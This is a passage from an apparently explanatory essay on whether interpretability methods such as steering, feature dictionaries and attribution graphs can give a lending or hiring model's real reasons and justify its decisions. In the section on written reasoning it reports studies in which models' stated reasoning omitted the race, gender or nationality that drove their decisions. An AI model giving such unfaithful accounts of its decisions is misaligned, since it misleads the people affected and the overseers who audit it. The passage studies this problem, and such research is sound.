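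Two experiments by Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how much the strength of steering matters. They steered a Llama model to translate English words into Spanish and a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense. Demonstrating the task in the prompt also changes a model's states, but the steering directions that worked were 26 times as long as the typical change of that kind for Llama and 77 times as long for Qwen. On a scale where 1 is the effect of copying in the states from such a prompt at the chosen layer and every later one, steering scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen. When the researchers shortened the directions to the length of the typical change, the scores fell to about 0.02 and 0.01.

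Despite that result, a model may still use a representation that has no effect at its natural size. Shih and colleagues also copied in the natural state at the chosen layer alone, which had almost no effect, but copying it in at every later layer as well produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. The information may reach the answer through several layers or tokens, so an intervention in one place could miss it.

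Changing the name in the text avoids both problems, because it changes the model's state wherever the name matters, and by the amount a name normally would. On that test, Gemma's decisions did not depend on race on average. The steering results support the fourth claim in the table, that race could change decisions if someone altered the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that steering may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. A lender that plans to modify Gemma has good reason to worry about the steering results, but they are not evidence that race counted against a particular applicant when the unmodified model made the decision.

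### A model that seemed fair until the context changed

A model can also treat groups equally with one set of instructions and unequally with another. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included a warning against bias. In a simple setting, the interview rates of the four openly available models they tested differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups.

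The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that language about diversity in one company's description caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they removed that language.

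One of these models was Gemma-3-12B, the model in the mortgage study. In that study, steering it towards Black-associated names turned approvals into refusals, but in hiring it favoured Black candidates. An auditor who used the steering experiment to predict whom Gemma would disadvantage in hiring would have been wrong.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal states. They found a direction $u$ that distinguished the two racial groups, and another for gender, from a separate set of artificial examples. For each direction, at every layer and token, they replaced the state $v$ with

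$$v'=v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u$$

The quantity $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the state lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the averages for the two groups. After the edit, every candidate has the same value on that direction. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. This result is much better evidence that a model relies on race than steering at 40 times the usual difference. The edit moves states to a point between the groups instead of far beyond them, and the difference in treatment largely disappears.

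The edit may have had other effects. Gemma-3-12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, an increase of 13.5 points. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would add half the racial gap and half the gender gap to the average. Even if both gaps had been 12 points, that would add only 12, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing a gender direction from models that recommend books and films made their recommendations for men and women differ more. An applicant should therefore be cautious about a claim that race did or did not matter if it rests only on what happened after such an edit.

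A trait can also affect a decision when no name reveals it. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymised résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are White. The colleges differ in other ways, but the edit reduced this gap too, even though the researchers had built it without any information about colleges. That suggests the models were inferring race. In a mortgage file, the county could provide a similar clue, and a test that changed only the name would not detect its influence.

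### Written reasoning that leaves out the bias

An applicant may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether race or gender affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them.

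One of these résumés described about 20 years of experience in information technology, mostly in government and the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview, but when the applicant was named Todd Baker, it wrote that the same background might keep him out of the top tier, and rejected him.

The considerations in such a text may still have influenced the model. Both versions listed the government background as a concern, and a résumé without it might have led to an interview under either name. But a consideration that applies equally to both candidates cannot explain why they got different answers. Similarly, a lender could truthfully write that late payments counted against an applicant, even if the model would not have counted them under another name.

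Models' reasoning can leave out even a factor that entirely determines their answers. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a 7-billion-weight chat model to decide loan applications by a simple rule, such as approving all Canadians. It learned to decide by nationality or gender alone but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. The problem also occurs when nobody has planted a bias. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and sometimes argued plausibly for "yes" both times.

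Asking for reasoning can still change the decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that, with one company's description in the prompt, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective.

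### If a race feature is missing or active

Written reasoning can omit race, so an applicant might check the list of active features instead. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma to look for features whose activation varied with the race associated with the applicant's name, after controlling for credit score, income, loan details and county. The features that varied most had no recognisable connection with race.

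They offer two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features, each of which changes only a little, or their dictionaries of about 16,000 features may have been too small to contain a feature for it. Repeating the search with a larger dictionary would help decide between these explanations, because finding a race feature would show that the original ones were too small, while finding none would make it more likely that the information is spread out.

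The second explanation is consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that a concept missing from a dictionary tends to end up in the error term. The average difference between the groups was small enough, compared with the whole state, that it could easily fit there.

Karvonen and Marks found tentative evidence that race features can be informative when they do appear. They estimated how much features affected the interview decision in simple prompts, and features related to race or gender seemed more prominent in models that later showed larger gaps in realistic prompts. But they tested only a few models, could have run the analysis in many ways, and got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which warnings against bias would fail.

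An active feature can mislead in the opposite way, by predicting a decision that it hardly affects. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found an example in *The Culture Within*, a study of how language models handle claims about national customs. In one scenario, a model advises someone in Thailand on giving feedback to a colleague. People there generally avoid direct criticism, but the prompt states the opposite. The researchers recorded whether the model followed the false claim or gave advice that fitted the actual custom.

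In Qwen-3.5-27B, one feature was active on 89% of the answers that resisted a false claim and on 37% of the others. It predicted resistance with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then changed the feature while the model wrote 200 answers.

| Intervention | Answers that resist the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Feature switched off | 46.2% |
| Feature switched on | 49.5% |
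| Random feature switched on | 46.0% |

Switching the feature on changed about 3% of answers, and switching it off did not change the rate. Arif and colleagues conclude that many directions carried the decision by that stage, and that this feature mostly reflected it. Preventing Llama 3.1 8B from drawing on the false claim as it answered had a much larger effect, raising its rate of resistance from 18% to 58%.

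An applicant who learns that no race feature was active can therefore infer only that this autoencoder did not isolate race where the investigator looked. Race may still have affected the margin through other features, the error term or a clue such as the county. If a race feature was active and its label is accurate, the model probably represented something about race. That is not evidence that race lowered the margin, since even the most active feature in the invented refusal barely changed the margin. Even if removing the race feature left the answer unchanged, the model might have used the same information by another route, as Qwen apparently did.

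A paired test on the applicant's own file is more informative. The lender could run the complete file, with its usual instructions, under 15 White-associated names and 15 Black-associated names. If the margin stays close to −0.8 under all 30, the name did not cause the refusal. If the model approves the file under 14 of the White-associated names and only one of the Black-associated names, it very probably responded to the race that the names suggest. If it approves the file under three or four names from each group, it is reacting to individual names. The applicant could complain about that too, but not as racial discrimination.

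The test is harder to interpret for other clues to race, such as the county. Changing the county might raise the margin because the model associates the county with a racial group, or because house prices are more stable elsewhere. To tell which, the lender would need to compare counties with similar housing markets but different racial makeups, and there may be few good matches.

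## Whether features with readable labels are the model's reasons

The attribution graph for the invented refusal resembles something a bank official might say: the applicant paid late, so the applicant is unreliable, so the answer is no. It is tempting to conclude that the graph states the model's reasons in the motivating sense, meaning the considerations on which it decided. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

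1. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone decides.
2. Some features stand for considerations, such as missed payments.
3. These features affect the output because of what they stand for.
4. Deciding in the light of a consideration takes nothing more than this.

If all four are true, a graph that faithfully describes how such features produced the output also states the model's reasons.

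Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) come close to saying this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the reason for a network's prediction lies in its internal mechanisms. They say an explanation should give the same outputs as the network, and its intermediate steps should match the network's activations layer by layer. An explanation that met this standard would be excellent evidence of the explanatory reasons for a refusal. But a correct causal account can leave out whether anyone acted for a reason, as in Davidson's example of a climber whose frightening thought made him lose his grip.

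### A diagnosis that the prompt did not mention

The best published example for the argument comes from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. They described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia.

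Features for preeclampsia were active, although the prompt did not contain the word. In the graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features, and the preeclampsia features promoted the two answers. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of that disorder.

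That result is much better evidence than a readable label, because the model gave an answer that made sense for a patient with the other illness. If the researchers had merely disrupted the model, it could have given an irrelevant answer. The symptoms, the suspected illness and the next question are also what a doctor would mention if a patient asked why the doctor wanted to know about her eyesight.

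A doctor would also consider that the answer would help tell the two illnesses apart, but the graph doesn't establish that the model did anything like this. The model could have learned only that texts about preeclampsia often mention eyesight, and the same features would still have promoted the same answer.

Lindsey and colleagues had this problem with another patient, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening shortness of breath and swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure, which received input from the swollen ankles and shortness of breath, promoted this suggestion. So did features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, but these received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to distinguish the two conditions. The researchers could not tell from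 the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each condition, or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced it.

A different kind of case could help test whether the model chooses a question by association or to compare diagnoses. In such a case, the most typical symptom of the leading diagnosis would also be typical of its rival, while a less typical symptom would separate them. A model that relied on association would ask about the typical symptom. If the model instead asked about the less typical one, and stopped doing so when researchers suppressed the rival diagnosis, that would be evidence that it had chosen the question to compare the two. Lindsey and colleagues describe their medical cases as simple, with textbook symptoms, and say that the model often seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel.

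### Neurons that speak for propositions

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) treats each neuron as a reason for or against propositions, with a strength that can be calculated. The method is based on a philosophical theory in which reasons behave like forces. Several reasons can act on the same belief, they can oppose each other, and their effects add up.

To apply the theory, the researchers choose a set of situations, such as a few hundred images with their correct labels. They record the neuron's activation in each situation, and the resulting list of numbers is its reasons vector. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. If $b(w_k)$ is the probability of situation $w_k$ beforehand, and $x_k$ is the neuron's activation there, the updated probability is

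$$b'(w_k)=\frac{e^{x_k}\,b(w_k)}{\sum_j e^{x_j}\,b(w_j)}$$

The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition $A$ depends on how much this update raises the odds of $A$:

$$D=\frac12\ln\left(\frac{b'(A)/b'(\text{not }A)}{b(A)/b(\text{not }A)}\right)$$

A positive strength means the neuron counts in favor of $A$, and a negative strength means it counts against $A$. An invented example uses a neuron in a lending model and four past applicants, each with a starting probability of one quarter.

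| Applicant | Outcome | Home | Activation $x_k$ | $e^{x_k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defaulted | Village | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Defaulted | Town | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | Repaid | Village | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Repaid | Town | −1 | 0.37 |

The odds of default start at 1 to 1. The update raises them to (7.39 + 2.72) to (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.4 to 1, so the strength is ½ ln 7.4 = 1.0. The same neuron also supports the proposition that the applicant lives in a village. Those odds rise to (7.39 + 1.00) to (2.72 + 0.37), or 2.7 to 1, which gives a strength of 0.5. Single neurons usually respond to several things, and Hornischer and Leitgeb count it as an advantage that the method can describe all of them.

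But the formula doesn't refer to the network's output, so the neuron would have the same strengths even if no later layer used it. The investigator also chooses the propositions and can calculate a strength for any of them, whether or not the network represents it separately. A strength therefore measures what the neuron's activation is evidence for, and it takes an intervention to find out whether the network uses that evidence.

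Hornischer and Leitgeb carried out such interventions on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. Strengths for propositions such as "the image depicts a 3", calculated from 1,024 test images, were weak for neurons in early layers and stronger for those in later layers. The researchers then took images of a given digit, picked the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and replaced each activation $a$ with $m-3a$, where $m$ is the neuron's average. For nine of the ten digits, this always stopped the network from recognising the digit. Making the network classify an image as a particular wrong digit was harder. A similar change to the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the wrong digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

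These changes are large. A neuron at its average activation would go to −2 times that average in the first experiment and −4 times that average in the second. The results therefore have the same weakness as those from steering at 40 times the usual difference.

The researchers also trained a copy of the network to make each output neuron respond more strongly to its own digit. The copy was just as accurate as the ordinary network and more resistant to noise designed to cause mistakes. With moderate noise, it got 78.6% of images right, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network. With stronger noise, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%.

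In another experiment, closer to lending, they trained networks on census data about 22,268 people in Alabama, including age, occupation and sex, to predict whether each person earned more than a threshold of $25,000 or $50,000. To measure fairness, they calculated how strongly the network's output score supported its prediction of a high income, and squared the difference between men and women. Adding this squared difference to the training objective reduced the difference for the $25,000 task without making the predictions worse. For the $50,000 task the difference was already negligible, but the added term improved a standard measure that compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction.

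A refused applicant can't conclude from a difference of zero that the network predicts high incomes equally often for men and women. Suppose the output score is +1 for everyone the network predicts to have a high income and −1 for everyone else. The strength is then 1 for both sexes, even if the network predicts a high income for 90% of the men and 10% of the women.

A more basic limit, which Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge, is that their theory concerns reasons for belief, not reasons for action. In the lending example, the neuron is a reason to expect default, but that is a reason to refuse the loan only if the lender wants to avoid defaults. A public fund for people rebuilding their finances might also expect default but treat that as a reason to help.

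Choosing a different proposition, such as "the right answer is deny", would not solve the problem. If a model has learned from past decisions, a neuron may support that proposition because lenders used to turn down people from a certain district. That history would help predict a refusal, but it wouldn't justify one.

### A topic is not yet a consideration

The argument also requires features to stand for considerations. A consideration that influences an official is a claim, such as that the applicant paid late twice, but the label "late payments" names only a topic. The feature with that label might be active on a file that says the applicant never paid late, or that the applicant's tenants did.

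Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point with a starker example. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers argues that people need to know which propositions (claims that can be true or false) a system represents and what attitude it has to each. For example, a system could believe that lenders often refuse members of some group without having that as a goal. He thinks sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Some features may correspond to whole propositions, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature.

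Researchers have made some progress on detecting how a model combines concepts. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that reads names and countries from a model's internal state, then works out which name goes with which country, for example that Greg lives in Italy. A lender could use a similar method on a joint mortgage application to check whether the model had attached the late payments to the right person. Feng and colleagues' method covers only the kinds of claim that researchers have prepared it for.

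Even for a single topic, an observer's label may not match what the feature represents. On the simplest view, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that on this view nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But a state carries information about many things at once. The neuron in the lending example carried information about both defaults and villages.

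The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore proposes stricter criteria for representation. A state must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task in question, and the state must be able to misrepresent. Suppose a feature labelled "late payments" is active on a file saying that the applicant has never paid late, and the model rejects the application. If the feature represents that the applicant paid late, it misrepresents the file, and the applicant can object that the model acted on a falsehood. If it represents only that the text mentions late payments, it is accurate, but an official would not count that mention against the applicant.

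*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement that a representation be capable of error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. That may be right for scientific purposes, but the possibility of error matters more to a refused applicant, who can correct a false motivating reason.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what it would take for a model to have something like a belief. They look for an internal representation that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false. It should be accurate, coherent across related claims, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output, though it may meet each requirement only partly.

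They want such a test partly so that people can check a model's stated justifications, such as those for recommending a job candidate, against its internal reasons. By their standards, an active "late payments" feature would be little evidence of the model's reasons. An investigator would want to see that the model's state differs between "the applicant paid late" and "the applicant did not pay late", that this difference is consistent across rewordings of the file, and that the decision changes with the state.

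### Whether the content does the work

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for the thing in the world that it represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Only the vehicle takes part in the computation. If an investigator subtracts the "late payments" direction from the invented model's state, the margin rises by 0.9, whatever the direction is called. The idea that the feature affects the output "because of what it stands for" therefore needs some explanation.

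Training could connect what a direction represents to its effect on the decision. Perhaps the model learned from text in which lenders turned down people who had paid late, and training gave the direction a negative effect on approval because it was active in those passages. The fact that the direction represents late payment would then help to explain why it has this effect, although that fact plays no separate part in the computation when the decision is made. Theories of this type, which Chalmers calls teleological, say that what a state represents depends on what it occurred with while the system was learning or evolving.

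Text about late payments often quotes reminders and letters from debt collectors. If the two always occurred together during training, a feature labelled "late payments" could be responding to either. An investigator could try to separate them with two files, one that reports late payments in plain figures and one that quotes a reminder sent by mistake to somebody who had paid. If the feature is active only on the second file, the model has been reacting to the language of debt collection, and a letter telling the applicant that late payments were the reason is wrong.

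In some cases researchers have evidence that a feature affects the model's answer because of its content. Lindsey and colleagues found that an arithmetic feature they labeled "6 plus 9" was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, which add up to 1995, the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. The texts have almost nothing else in common, so the sum is by far the best explanation of where the feature is active and why it changes the answer as it does.

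Chalmers describes a similar result for a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers learned to read from its internal state whether the piece on a given square was black or white. When they changed that state to represent the other colour, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Reading the colour alone would not have shown that the network used it to choose moves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a network may not use what researchers can read from it.

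A late payment is harder to isolate than a sum or a playing piece because no rule determines in advance what should follow from it. But the arithmetic result suggests looking for a feature that keeps its meaning across very different texts, and whose replacement changes the decision in the way we would expect from the new content.

Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of components. They note that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any of these levels as the real one. If networks are similar, the disagreements between dictionaries and between circuits may have no single right answer, and the model's reasons would seem to depend on which account the investigator chose.

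Differences in wording are sometimes harmless. An official can truthfully say "because you paid late" to one person and "because your March rent was overdue" to another about the same refusal. Rival labels such as "unreliable" and "overstretched" are harder to reconcile. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Even if they are right, the lender would need to show that its account was close to that explanation.

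### Taking something as a reason

Suppose that a feature does represent that the applicant paid late, and that this content explains the feature's effect. Even then, the late payments may not have been the model's reason for refusing. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains an extra condition for inference that the philosopher Paul Boghossian has proposed. To infer from the rain that the ground is wet, a person must take the rain to support that conclusion. This "taking" need not involve thoughts about one's own thoughts, but it is something the person does, and it is part of why others can hold people responsible for reasoning badly. Pamela Hieronymi similarly argues that someone acts for a reason by taking a consideration to settle whether to act.

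On these views, an official who refuses a loan because of late payments doesn't just react to them but treats them as relevant to whether to lend. The graph's edge of +1.8 from "late payments" to "unreliable borrower" measures how much the first feature influences the second. It would be the same whether or not the model treated late payments as evidence that the borrower is unreliable.

Finding another feature labelled "late payments are a reason to refuse" would not help. Lewis Carroll described the problem in an 1895 dialogue about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Each time Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that the earlier ones support the conclusion, the tortoise asks why he should draw the conclusion from the larger set. If taking premises to support a conclusion were just one more belief, a person would need another belief to connect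 it with the rest, and so on without end. Similarly, an extra feature would be one more node with edges of its own. So if taking is real, it probably consists in how a system moves between states, and defenders of the condition need to explain what that movement looks like in a human brain as well as in a network.

Some philosophers have given accounts of inference that machines could more easily satisfy. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum say that a basic inference needs only a rule built into the mind that applies because of the structure of the thoughts, as "if something is F, it is G" applies to any F. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that language models handle such structure poorly. Cameron Buckner requires less, and counts some judgments of similarity as inferences. He gives the example of lions that don't normally hunt giraffes but have learned to attack one that is stuck in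 a sandy riverbed. He thinks a lioness makes an inference when she recognises a new scene as another of those occasions. A mortgage model that groups an applicant with unreliable borrowers described in its training text might also meet Buckner's standard.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. An association is a link that makes one thought bring up another, as "Paris" brings up "France", and argument does not remove it. Someone who got sick after eating fish may still feel ill at the smell of it after learning that poison, not the fish, was to blame. Associations fade when the two things stop occurring together, or when one of them is paired with something pleasant or unpleasant instead. Gottlieb and colleagues compare further training on text to ending the old pairing, and training on human ratings to introducing a new one. They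 conclude that the known ways of changing how a model moves from one state to the next are ways of changing associations.

One objection is that people often change a model's answers by giving it information. For the invented refusal, a lender could add a sentence saying that the bank's computer had delayed both payments through no fault of the applicant. If the late payments worked like the smell of lutefisk, the margin would stay near −0.8. But a feature for bank errors might send −1.8 to "unreliable borrower", which would cancel the effect of the late payments and bring the margin to +0.1. The "late payments" feature would be just as active but would no longer count against the applicant.

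Gottlieb and colleagues would not accept this as evidence of reasoning. They argue that, on the main theories, a person can act for a reason only if they believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and the weights do not change while it reads a prompt. So nothing in the prompt can become a belief or a motivating reason for the model. If this argument works, it applies to everything in the mortgage file, including the late payments, because the file reaches the model only through the prompt.

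The weak point is the claim that beliefs must be in the weights. Chalmers distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would hold in its weights, from active judgements, which it would hold in its activations. People also act on active judgements. An official may read that two payments were late, refuse the loan, and forget the file by the next morning, but the late payments were still the official's reason. If a passing judgement is enough for the official, a model with frozen weights may also have reasons, though this does not establish that it does.

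### Reasons without a mind

A defender of the argument can also accept that the model may have no mind, and ask what an account of its reasons would need to contain anyway. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a record of a system's judgements and goals as they occur, and "reason logging", which adds links from earlier entries to the later ones they helped to produce. A log of the invented refusal might look like this:

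| Entry | Attitude | Proposition | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgement | The applicant made two payments late | |
| 2 | Judgement, 70% confident | The applicant will fall behind on this loan | 1 |
| 3 | Goal | Refuse loans that are likely to fall behind | |
| 4 | Action | Answer B | 2, 3 |

The attribution graph has some of this log's links but few of its propositions. It has nothing that corresponds to the goal in entry 3, which would turn a reason to expect default into a reason to refuse. Chalmers thinks autoencoder features might turn out to represent goals, but he saw no clear evidence of this in published work. In early 2025 he expected the programme to take decades.

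To avoid arguments about machine minds, he suggests speaking of generalised attitudes, which a system can have without any mental life. For example, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. Speaking this way makes the argument from features to reasons much easier to defend but less interesting, because by the same standard a scorecard that subtracts 20 points for a late payment has a reason too. Most people would say the late payment was a reason for whoever wrote the scorecard.

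A stricter notion of a reason could still be purely functional, depending only on what a state does. It might require that the state represent a consideration, change the decision in the appropriate direction, and stop influencing it when further information makes the consideration irrelevant. The thermostat and the scorecard fail the last requirement. The mortgage model would pass if the sentence about the bank's computer changed its answer, and if many other good excuses did too while bad ones did not. The bad excuses are needed because a model that accepted every excuse would be responding only to the presence of one.

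Language models can plausibly meet such requirements in general. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that they can draw reasonable conclusions across a wide range of subjects and that this amounts to inference. But this general ability doesn't show how a model reached a particular answer. Gottlieb and colleagues also note that an ability can involve inference without the whole system inferring anything. For example, the human visual system infers distances from ambiguous images, but we don't usually say that a person reasons their way to seeing a chair.

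Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks that people often don't need to look inside the model. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what something will do: using physics, using knowledge of how it is designed to work, or taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent and asking what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Calculating its next move from the physics of its circuits is hopeless, but a person can make a fair guess by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win.

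People ordinarily explain official decisions in this way, for example by saying that a judge gave a light sentence because the judge believed the offender was sorry. Zerilli argues that an explanation of this form is often good enough for assessing an automated decision if it also tracks the system's behaviour. For the mortgage model, the explanation might be that it aims to avoid bad loans and takes late payments as a sign that a loan will go bad. A lender could test this explanation by using it to predict the model's decisions on new files.

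If Zerilli is right, a lender can state the model's reasons without an attribution graph. Zerilli's argument defends reason-giving explanations, but not the claim that reasons are features. How well it defends them depends on which behaviour the explanations have to predict. The version of Gemma that approved every application probably did so because A is a more common letter than B. The explanation "It wants to lend to everyone" predicts all of its decisions, but if the lender changed the prompt so that A meant "deny", the same model would probably refuse everyone, and the explanation would fail. Investigators need to test a description in terms of beliefs and goals on unusual prompts as well as typical ones, and knowing the mechanism helps them decide which unusual prompts to try.

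The description could still be only a convenient story, but so could a human explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that researchers had secretly altered. The paper is about language models that explain human decisions, but the rule it proposes applies just as well to people explaining a model's decisions. Under that rule, a plausible account is a rationale, and it counts as an explanation only if the evidence distinguishes it from equally plausible alternatives.

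A lender that followed this rule could tell the applicant that the software had registered two late payments, that these had lowered the score by 0.9, and that the software approved the same file with the bank's admission of fault added. To write that the software refused because it judged the applicant likely to default, the lender would also need evidence that the software had made that judgement and that the refusal depended on it.

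## Whether the model's reasons can justify the decision

Zerilli observes that most research on explaining AI decisions aims to help people judge whether those decisions are justified. Suppose a lender has a complete and faithful account of the refusal in the invented example, and everyone agrees that the features in it are the model's motivating reasons. Suppose also that the −0.3 that no feature captured turns out to come from the credit score of 610, so the lender can name every influence on the margin of −0.8. The applicant could still ask whether the refusal was right.

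### Two lenders with the same graph

A bank and a credit union both receive this application. They use the same model with the same instructions, so both refuse with a margin of −0.8 and obtain the same attribution graph, in which late payments lower the margin by 0.9 and "rural place names" lowers it by 0.1. A rule forbids the bank from giving a home's location any weight in a lending decision. No such rule applies to the credit union, which can point out that homes in remote villages take longer to sell after a default.

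If everything else is in order, the credit union can defend its refusal, but the bank cannot because it has broken its rule. The graphs are identical, so they cannot explain this difference. Even a complete account of the model is therefore not enough to justify a refusal.

The wording of the rule also matters. Without the place names, the margin would have been −0.7 and the bank would still have refused, so a milder rule that forbade only refusals that depend on location would have allowed this one. For an applicant with a margin of −0.05, the same contribution of −0.1 would break both rules, because without it the margin would be positive.

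Adding the bank's rule to the prompt could change the graph, for example by activating a feature that suppresses the place names. But the rule binds the bank whether or not it is in the prompt. A lender could type in a rule that nobody has made, or leave out one that applies to it, and the model would respond only to the text.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, draw a similar line. An explanation describes how someone or something reached a decision, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. One of their examples is an applicant with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults, whose risk score is a sum:

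$$0.4+0.2+0.3-0.1=0.8$$

The model's average output is 0.4. The low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3, and the job subtracts 0.1, for a score of 0.8. The lender refuses because this score is above its threshold. The sum explains the score, but it doesn't justify the lender's choice of threshold or the use of income at all.

Their definition of justification depends on what people accept, so it is looser than requiring a reason that justifies the decision. People sometimes accept bad grounds and reject good ones. For example, a letter explaining a refusal could satisfy the applicant without showing that the refusal was right.

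### What a justification has to establish

To justify the refusal, a lender has to show at least that each consideration is permissible and has the right weight, that the facts are true, that the lender has the authority to decide, and that using such a model is defensible at all. Features and circuits help establish some of these much more than others.

The feature list is useful for finding out which considerations need defending. Without it, the bank might never have noticed the place names. But the list does not settle whether a consideration is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that when people are given a description of a model's rules, they usually rely on intuition, without acknowledging it, to work out why the rules are that way and whether they are justified.

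People can sometimes judge a model's reasons by checking them against what they already know. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a medical model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the data had done better because they went to hospital sooner and received more attention there. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that the disease itself was not protecting them. Selbst and Barocas ask what a doctor would make of a model that found the same pattern for skin cancer. The doctor would have no familiar explanation for it, but it would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for that reason.

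People can also come up with a familiar story too easily. Another model, trained to distinguish wolves from huskies, relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background, and people readily explain this by saying that wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered this result but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suggest that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

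"Rural place names" has the same problem. The credit union can say that village homes are hard to sell. If the contribution had been +0.1, it could have said that people in villages move less often and keep up their payments. Because the credit union could explain either sign, its explanation is poor evidence for the weight. It would need figures on how often village loans fail and how much it recovers when they do.

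The account gives more precise weights than a bank official could. Late payments count 1.5 times as much as the loan-to-value ratio, and they outweigh the steady job by 0.2. A contribution of −0.9 divides the odds of the letter A by about 2.5, since $e^{0.9}\approx 2.5$. But that figure is not an estimate of how much late payments raise the odds of default. To judge whether the weight is right, the lender needs repayment records for similar borrowers and a policy on how much risk to accept. A circuit description also makes it possible to check whether the model treats similar applicants consistently. If late payments contribute −0.9 for one applicant and −0.3 for a very similar one, the lender has to defend the difference.

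Whether the facts the model uses are true depends mostly on whether the file is accurate. Suppose two applicants have identical files that record two late payments, but one of them actually paid on time. The model produces the same graph for both, so the graph cannot reveal the error, though it does show the applicant which entry to check. Features are more useful when the file is correct but the model has misread it, for example by treating a tenant's late payments as the applicant's.

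The lender's authority depends even less on what happens inside the model. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) considers whether that authority could come from consent. Accepting another's power can be an exercise of freedom, but only if the consent is informed and voluntary. People often do not know when an automated system is judging them or how it works. Features might help explain how it works, but they cannot make the consent voluntary. If every lender in the area uses such a model, the applicant can avoid it only by giving up on a mortgage.

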